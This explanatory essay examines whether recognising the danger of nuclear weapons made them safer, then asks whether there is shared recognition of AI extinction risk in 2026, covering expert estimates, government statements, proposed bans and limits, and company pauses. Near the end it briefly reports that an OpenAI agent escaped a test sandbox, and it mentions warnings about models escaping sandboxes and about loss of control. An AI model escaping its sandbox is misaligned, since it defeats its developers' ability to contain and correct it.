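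## Did recognising the danger make nuclear weapons safer?

The argument that recognising the danger made nuclear weapons safer assumes that leaders' fear of nuclear war made it less likely. Leaders have certainly feared it, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But over the same 81 years the nuclear powers also threatened one another with retaliation, worried about the cost of their arsenals and, at the end of the Cold War, stopped being enemies for a while. Any of these could explain why they held back. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on American nuclear strategy, says that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain important choices American leaders have made about nuclear weapons. Because there is only one history to study, the best available test is to find times when fear rose or fell and see what else changed.

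### Early warnings and growing arsenals

Officials and scientists warned of the danger before the first bomb exploded. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told President Harry Truman that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (Weiner, 2023, *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*). In June 1945, a group of bomb-project scientists led by James Franck warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

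In 1946 fear of the bomb led the United States, then the only country that had it, to propose an international authority to control atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, said the delegates had to choose between "the quick and the dead". The United States offered to give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side trusted the other enough to accept its order of events, and the plan failed.

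The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. That autumn J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, joined other government advisers in opposing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* concludes that the country ignored Oppenheimer and rushed to build and deploy a dangerous technology.

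Estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen give an idea of how the world's arsenals grew as the warnings accumulated.

| Year | Warning or agreement | Warheads worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan | About 10 |
| 1955 | Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others warn that hydrogen bombs might end the human race | About 3,000 |
| 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis | Almost 30,000 |
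| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | About 38,000 |
| 1986 | Three years after the first major studies of nuclear winter | About 70,000 |

The number of nuclear weapons did not fall until after 1986, long after people had recognised the danger, which suggests that recognition alone was not enough to limit them. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist, offers a partial explanation in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He argues that in the 1940s people still disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's existence. Many scientists and politicians called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw the threat, governments had built their defences around the weapons and would have found it hard to give them up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge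 dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers.

This helps explain why the talks of 1946 failed. It does less to explain why the number of warheads almost doubled between 1970 and 1986, when both superpowers knew very well what the weapons could do. In those years each government feared falling behind as well as nuclear war.

### The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

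The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest case of fear leading to precautions. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. To end the crisis, the Soviet Union removed the missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

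Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", because messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. The link made sense mainly as a precaution against a war that neither side wanted, since it saved no money and deterrence alone does not explain it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, but its causes are less clear. Talks on a ban had begun in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the public pressure came from fear of radioactive fallout rather than of nuclear war. Fallout had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and was turning up in milk and children's teeth. The treaty greatly reduced it by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Underground tests were still allowed, and the United States carried out more tests after the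 treaty than before it. Governments had reduced a harm that scientists could measure in their own citizens without giving up the development of new weapons.

Kennedy also warned in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced the bomb and the existing nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Fear of a world with many nuclear states helped bring the treaty about, but a country that already has the bomb benefits from denying it to others whether or not it fears for humanity. Allies such as Japan and West Germany could also rely on American protection instead of paying for their own weapons. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence than the hotline that recognising a danger helps to reduce it, even if the treaty did more to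 make nuclear weapons safer.

### Nuclear winter and the end of the Cold War

In 1983 scientists announced that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might chill the whole planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Both superpowers learned of this new danger at about the same time. In a New York Times interview in February 1985, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter with the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in 1815. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

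When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used that sentence in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before scientists announced their findings on nuclear winter, so the findings cannot have been its origin. Gorbachev's account of his motives also came many years later, and he had some reason to present them in a good light. The Pentagon treated the same research as a further argument for deterrence and for the missile defences it hoped to build. The findings probably reinforced fears that both leaders already had, but they did not determine how the leaders responded to those fears.

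A 1987 treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and another in 1991 reduced long-range weapons. The world's stock of warheads eventually fell from about 70,000 to about 12,000. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) attributes Gorbachev's approaches to the West partly to the Soviet Union's economic problems and partly to deep concern about nuclear war.

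The timing suggests that better relations did more than fear to reduce nuclear arsenals. People were most afraid in the early 1980s, when arsenals were still growing. After the Cold War the threat "pretty much vanished from public consciousness" (Wright, 2022, *What's so funny about nuclear war?*), yet arsenals shrank by roughly half in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia could not afford to maintain what it had inherited, and neither side had much use for thousands of ageing weapons.

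Fear may still have contributed indirectly, by encouraging Gorbachev to seek the better relations that made the cuts possible. If so, its effect depended a good deal on who was in office. Rendall writes that leaders express pious hopes for disarmament but do not face up to the changes it would require, and he describes Gorbachev as the major exception. He also blames the West for failing to reciprocate, especially by expanding NATO towards Russia, though Russia's neighbours had their own reasons for wanting to join.

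Fewer warheads make the worst possible war less severe, but they don't necessarily make a war less likely. Even after the reduction, a war could still cause a global famine. The largest war that Lili Xia's team modelled involved 4,400 warheads, and the nuclear powers still have more than twice that number available for use.

### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

The usual explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence is hard to separate from recognition of the danger, because the threat works only on an enemy who believes that retaliation would be terrible. Any further effect of recognition should be easiest to see in wars against opponents who had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the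 Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although both failed to win.

Some scholars explain this by a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that using these weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. But commanders in those wars also had few suitable targets, and governments worried about angering allies, setting a precedent and drawing in another nuclear power. The taboo probably mattered, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other factors in these cases.

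The long peace may also be due to chance. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in the modern era. If they broke out at random at that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of going 81 years without one. The long peace is therefore only modest evidence that anything special has prevented war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* considers the American response out of proportion to the threat, but accepts that those costly policies may have prevented a nuclear tragedy.

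Several incidents suggest that luck played a part:

- On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface near Cuba. They did not know it had a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him.
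- In November 1979, computers at American command centres displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.
- On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

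Accounts of these incidents can exaggerate how close they came to war. Other Soviet submariners have questioned the story about B-59. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But even small chances add up over several incidents. If there were ten such incidents, the combined chance of nuclear war was about 10% if each had a 1% chance of leading to one, and about 40% if each had a 5% chance. The absence of nuclear war is compatible with either figure.

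The near misses are also mixed evidence on whether recognising the danger made nuclear weapons safer. Arkhipov and Petrov presumably hesitated because they understood what a mistake would mean. But each superpower also feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack, so it kept many of them ready to launch within minutes, which left little time to discover a false alarm. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

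Leaders can also exploit a danger that everyone recognises. A government that knows its rival is terrified of nuclear war may push harder in a crisis, expecting the rival to back down first. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. This did not keep them out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although it probably helped them end it. Something similar may have happened in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, in SIPRI's judgement, probably had nuclear roles. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

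### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and call it *p*. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Rendall thinks the yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The table shows what different values imply.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 81 years | Chance of nuclear war in a century | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
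|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | More than 99.9% | 0.01% | About 690,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% | 138 |
| 1% | 44% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 19% | 87% | 34 |

People can learn little from having avoided nuclear war so far, as the second column shows. At a yearly risk of 1%, the world would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Someone who takes the past 81 years as proof that deterrence is safe is like the NASA officials Rendall describes, who grew relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* was destroyed.

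The fourth column gives the basis for Rendall's claim that catastrophe is inevitable if nothing changes. He compares nuclear deterrence to air travel. Flights land safely mainly because of skill and good design, but an airline that flies for long enough will eventually crash a plane.

The claim depends on the risk not falling towards zero. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who defended deterrence, pointed out that in 8,000 years humanity might have other concerns and colonies in space. Rendall replies that the Cold War record does not suggest people have nearly that long, and that only radical changes in international relations could keep the peace for that long. So the dispute is about whether governments will make those changes. Precautions matter even if they never remove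 the danger, since cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk over a century from 63% to 39%.

### Why governments keep a risk they recognise

According to Rendall, leaders continue to rely on deterrence, even if they know it will eventually fail, because its benefits come now and most of its expected harm comes later. The figures in the following example are invented, except for the 2%, which matches the historical average of two great-power wars a century.

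| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a great-power war | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of one within 40 years | 55% | 18% |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 million | 25 million |

In this example nuclear weapons make war much rarer but multiply the expected deaths by 25. A person with 40 years left to live would probably see a great-power war without the weapons, but probably not with them. Each later generation faces the same choice and may decide the same way until the war arrives. Rendall writes in an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, that deterrence gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves later generations to deal with the consequences.

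Recognising a danger can help it persist. Everyone fears nuclear war, and that fear makes nuclear weapons useful for preventing other wars. Giving them up would mean accepting a higher risk of a conventional war soon to avoid a far worse war at some unknown date. Rendall argues that disarmament would be feasible under an international government able to enforce it, but that states value their sovereignty more.

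The argument assumes that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, which the historical record cannot prove. If they don't, a country that keeps them is running the risk for nothing. But the lock-in only requires governments to *believe* that deterrence works.

### What people fear and what they would accept

Opinion polls suggest that people do not make this calculation deliberately. Many believe that nuclear war will affect them personally but treat other problems as more urgent. In two online surveys from 2018 that Rendall cites, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. In three Russian polls between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents agreed that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet by mid-2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, both Americans and Russians were more worried about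 inflation.

When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was "something to worry about for the distant future". In one survey at the University of New Hampshire, 44% of students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. More than half took part in campaigns on issues such as human rights and the environment, but only 12% were involved in anything directly related to nuclear war.

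People can also fear nuclear weapons without knowing much about them. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, only 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with the weapons' effects. This raises the question of whether people would be more cautious if they knew more.

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Half of each group saw infographics about nuclear winter. Everyone then read a fictional news report of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether they would support nuclear retaliation. Support was 16% lower among Americans who had seen the infographics than among those who had not, and 13% lower among Britons, according to *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current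 risks*, a summary by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Ingram works. It was 36% lower among US Democrats and 33% lower among British Conservatives, whose parties were then in government.

These are relative changes from a low starting point. *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* reports that fewer than one in five participants in either country backed nuclear retaliation. If 20 people in 100 would otherwise have supported it, a 16% reduction means about three fewer supporters. That is a real effect for a few pictures, but the poll did not show how long it would last, and participants were not under the pressure a president would feel.

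In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans were willing to use nuclear weapons. They asked a representative sample to imagine a war that Iran had begun by attacking an American ship. The United States could continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the Iranian city of Mashhad to force a surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred to drop it. When it would kill 2 million, 48% still preferred to drop it, and about 60% said they would approve if the president did.

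The two experiments are compatible because they tested different situations. Ingram asked about retaliating against a country with thousands of warheads and told some participants how a large war might starve people everywhere. Sagan and Valentino described a single strike on a country that could not strike back, where the victims would be foreigners and the alternative was American deaths. Together, the results suggest that much of the public's restraint comes from fear of what a nuclear war would do to people like themselves. That fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' point that even a selfish leader has reason to avoid nuclear war. The results also suggest that the taboo would do little to protect countries without nuclear weapons if it depended on public opinion alone.

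### Fear of the danger and fear of the rival

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, tried to explain why states repeatedly fail to protect humanity from dangers that could destroy it. He built on securitization theory, which studies how politicians and others persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies extraordinary measures. When they want to protect all of humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritization, and Sears wanted to know why it usually fails. Abstracts of his work appear in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

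His answer is that the great powers can describe the same danger in two ways. They can present it as a threat to humanity, which gives them a reason to act together. Or they can present it as a matter of national security, so that the threat is a rival who might get ahead. Sears argues that three things influence which description prevails:

- how stable the balance of power is;
- how much influence groups with a stake in the matter have at home;
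- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

If the national description wins, governments fear the rival more than the danger they share, and collective action fails.

The failure of international control in the 1940s, one of Sears' three case studies, shows how governments can recognise a danger and still increase it. American and Soviet leaders could both see that atomic war would be terrible, but each government also feared a world in which only the other had the bomb. Building more weapons was a reasonable way to become safer from a national point of view, but it increased the danger to humanity as a whole. Sears therefore claims that treating an existential threat as a national-security problem can make it worse. He proposes "existential security", a policy that aims to protect humankind instead of any one state.

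Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the strategic thinking of rival great powers gave deterrence an intellectual justification and obscured the alternative. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that they describe both as either apocalyptic or indispensable to national survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but ask whether a policy of existential security would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The worry is reasonable, because someone would have to decide what humanity's safety required and enforce it.

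A weakness of Sears' theory is that whenever talks fail, one can say the national point of view prevailed, and the failure itself may be the main evidence for this. Sears also examined AI since 2014 and the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention is a useful check on the theory. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to ban a whole class of weapons while they were still rivals. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. How useful governments think a weapon is may therefore matter as much as how they describe the threat.

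Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation, based on how people think about time. Calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time might end, but they argue that policymakers treat nuclear weapons as compatible with an indefinite future. Poll respondents have a similar attitude, seeing nuclear war as a serious danger that belongs to some later date. The explanations could all be partly right. A leader might fear a rival today, expect deterrence to hold for the rest of the decade and see no reason to think further ahead.

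### Arms control after New START

Fear of the rival now outweighs recognition of the shared danger. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's forces. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their nuclear weapons. The treaty on land-based missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 had already collapsed in 2019. *Framing the Bomb* treats that year as the start of a "Third Nuclear Age" of failing agreements and multiplying rivalries.

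In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep New START's main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that negotiations had still not begun by late September. The conference held every few years to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row.

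The table gives estimates by SIPRI (2026). The stockpile consists of warheads available for use, and the total also includes retired warheads.

| Country | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Total, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
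| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, from 12,241 a year earlier. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes this entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling weapons they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130, partly because of a revised estimate of Russia's forces and partly because China, India and North Korea added warheads. Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. The United States and Russia have also stopped exchanging official figures under New START. Outsiders now know less about both arsenals, and governments that know less about a rival's forces have more reason to assume the worst.

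On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on cutting their arsenals. China has always refused to join Russia and the United States in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed it as a recycled vow.

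The declaration meets part of the definition of shared recognition, since each leader has stated the danger in front of the others. But leaders have behaved very differently after making it. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and used the threat of its nuclear weapons to warn other countries not to interfere.

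## Is there shared recognition of the danger from AI?

The best-known statement about the danger from AI came from scientists and company heads rather than presidents. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the statement's signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

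The statement gave no probability, named no cause and proposed no remedy, which made it easier for people with very different views to sign. Agreement about a danger can cover any of four things:

- that the disaster is possible;
- how likely it is;
- what would cause it;
- what to do about it.

Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear war is possible and broadly agrees on how it would happen. Governments have agreed on some remedies, though they have never agreed on how likely such a war is. The heads of several leading AI companies now say publicly that an AI disaster is possible and that development should slow down, but the president of the United States calls talk of the danger a hoax.

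### How likely do people think it is?

Concern about AI did not grow steadily after 2023. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. By September he was urging the industry to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

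A resignation that month brought the subject to a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training language models. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. The estimate of more than 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, not Coxon. It covered "the next decade", which runs to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is considerably more alarming.

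Other researchers then joined in. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early AI safety paper with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The table adds figures collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
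|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Doom" | Not stated | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom" | Not stated | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

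Scribner points out that these people mean different things by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Musk and Hinton might therefore give similar figures but disagree about whether anyone would survive. Hinton's estimates have also changed. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments, and then, in April 2024, more than 50% for "the existential threat". In August 2026 he gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

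Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's guess, but the answers still depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. When the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%, although this narrower outcome can't be more likely. In newer research from MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if AI development stayed on its current path. Scribner reports 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information, the lowest of the risks in the chart. Those figures are high for so short a period, but they don't measure the risk of extinction.

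The public seems less worried than the researchers who spoke out in September. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Hubinger's minimum estimate is 10%, for AI alone and over a single decade.

Some critics reject the numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a percentage from an "alignment science lead" sounds like an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky uses an older distinction between risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, as in a lottery, and uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to construct a distribution. Gunitsky classes existential threats as uncertainty and accepts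 percentages only as statements of personal confidence.

This is a fair warning against false precision, but it applies to nuclear war as well. No two nuclear powers have destroyed each other in a war, and estimates of how likely that is differ enormously, but governments still took precautions. Others can also learn from a personal estimate how seriously its author takes the danger, which they need to know before they can count on that person's restraint.

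In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. This is compatible with his own estimate of the risk if that estimate is based on a forecast of how carefully people will act.

### What would cause the disaster?

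People who agree that AI could be disastrous often fear different disasters. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that many researchers fear people using AI to wipe out their adversaries more than they fear AI agents deciding to end humanity. Others fear losing control of the systems. Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey".

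The difference affects what each group would consider a precaution. If the main danger is a terrorist asking for help with a virus, companies can refuse such requests and keep the most capable models away from the public. These measures do little to stop a system that evades its developers. A government that worries only about misuse by foreigners may even want to build the most capable system first.

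Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told ABC News that the arguments for doom "just don't really hold water". He considers them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps the companies recruit. The point about recruitment has some merit, since a company gains prestige if people believe it is handling the most dangerous technology in the world. But recruitment cannot explain why someone would resign over the danger, and a company's motive for issuing a warning does not make the warning false. Guerrero-Saade's complaint about the arguments themselves is harder to answer as long as even Coxon finds it difficult to describe a scenario.

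Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, outsiders may underestimate how worried they are. More evidence about AI would not remove this obstacle to shared recognition, because each company has to judge its rivals partly by what they say in public.

### What governments have said

Officials' public statements are the main evidence of what governments believe. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed only that such harm was possible, and they called it catastrophic rather than existential.

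The US government has since moved away from recognizing the danger. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that on 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the people spreading it were the same ones who warned about climate change. Many senior officials acknowledge some drawbacks, such as a temporary fall in white-collar employment, but they expect AI to be as beneficial as steam power or electricity. Trump's position puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. These companies are asking for more supervision than the government wants to give, which is unusual.

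Gunitsky mentions two different warnings that Chinese officials gave in the same month. The minister of state security wrote that *American* AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the internet regulator warned that advanced models could escape from the isolated environments, or "sandboxes", where developers test them. The minister's warning fits Nathan Sears' account of how great powers turn a common danger into a threat from a rival. The regulator's warning offers a better basis for cooperation, because a model could escape in either country. Neither warning was about superintelligence ending humanity.

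The two governments therefore have hardly any shared recognition of the danger. Even if officials on both sides were privately afraid, a Chinese leader who read Trump's post would have little reason to expect the United States to hold back, and in a race between states, each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

### Ban it, limit it or carry on

The proposals of late 2026 range from a prohibition to no new restrictions. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements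 against superintelligence and using export controls to prevent it elsewhere.

The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equalled people at many kinds of work could therefore be illegal, although most people who fear superintelligence mean something far more capable. Such a broad definition allows the law to apply before a system is plainly beyond human control, but it also gives many more companies a reason to oppose the bill.

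Several people at the AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks "an existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely result of the present course. The bill is nevertheless unlikely to pass in Congress, which has struggled to agree on milder rules. One milder proposal, the Kill Switch Act, introduced by a Democrat and a Republican, would require the largest companies to be able to disable their systems quickly.

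OpenAI's leaders propose limits instead of a ban. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles: companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen them as safety methods improve, and a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit.

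As a yardstick OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a long text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came, the model's loss *L* is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text, and

perplexity = e<sup>*L*</sup>

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies to train models below a certain perplexity until they could monitor them well enough.

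Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's record of loss over time and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore keep improving its models at that stage without crossing the limit.

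Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall on an index that combines many tests, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still help people who need time to develop safeguards.

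Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. These omissions matter more than the choice of measure, because even a company that fears superintelligence and would gladly stop if its rivals did needs to know whether they have stopped.

### Has agreement changed what companies do?

Companies have changed their behaviour a little. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each leading model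 before using it to improve later ones.

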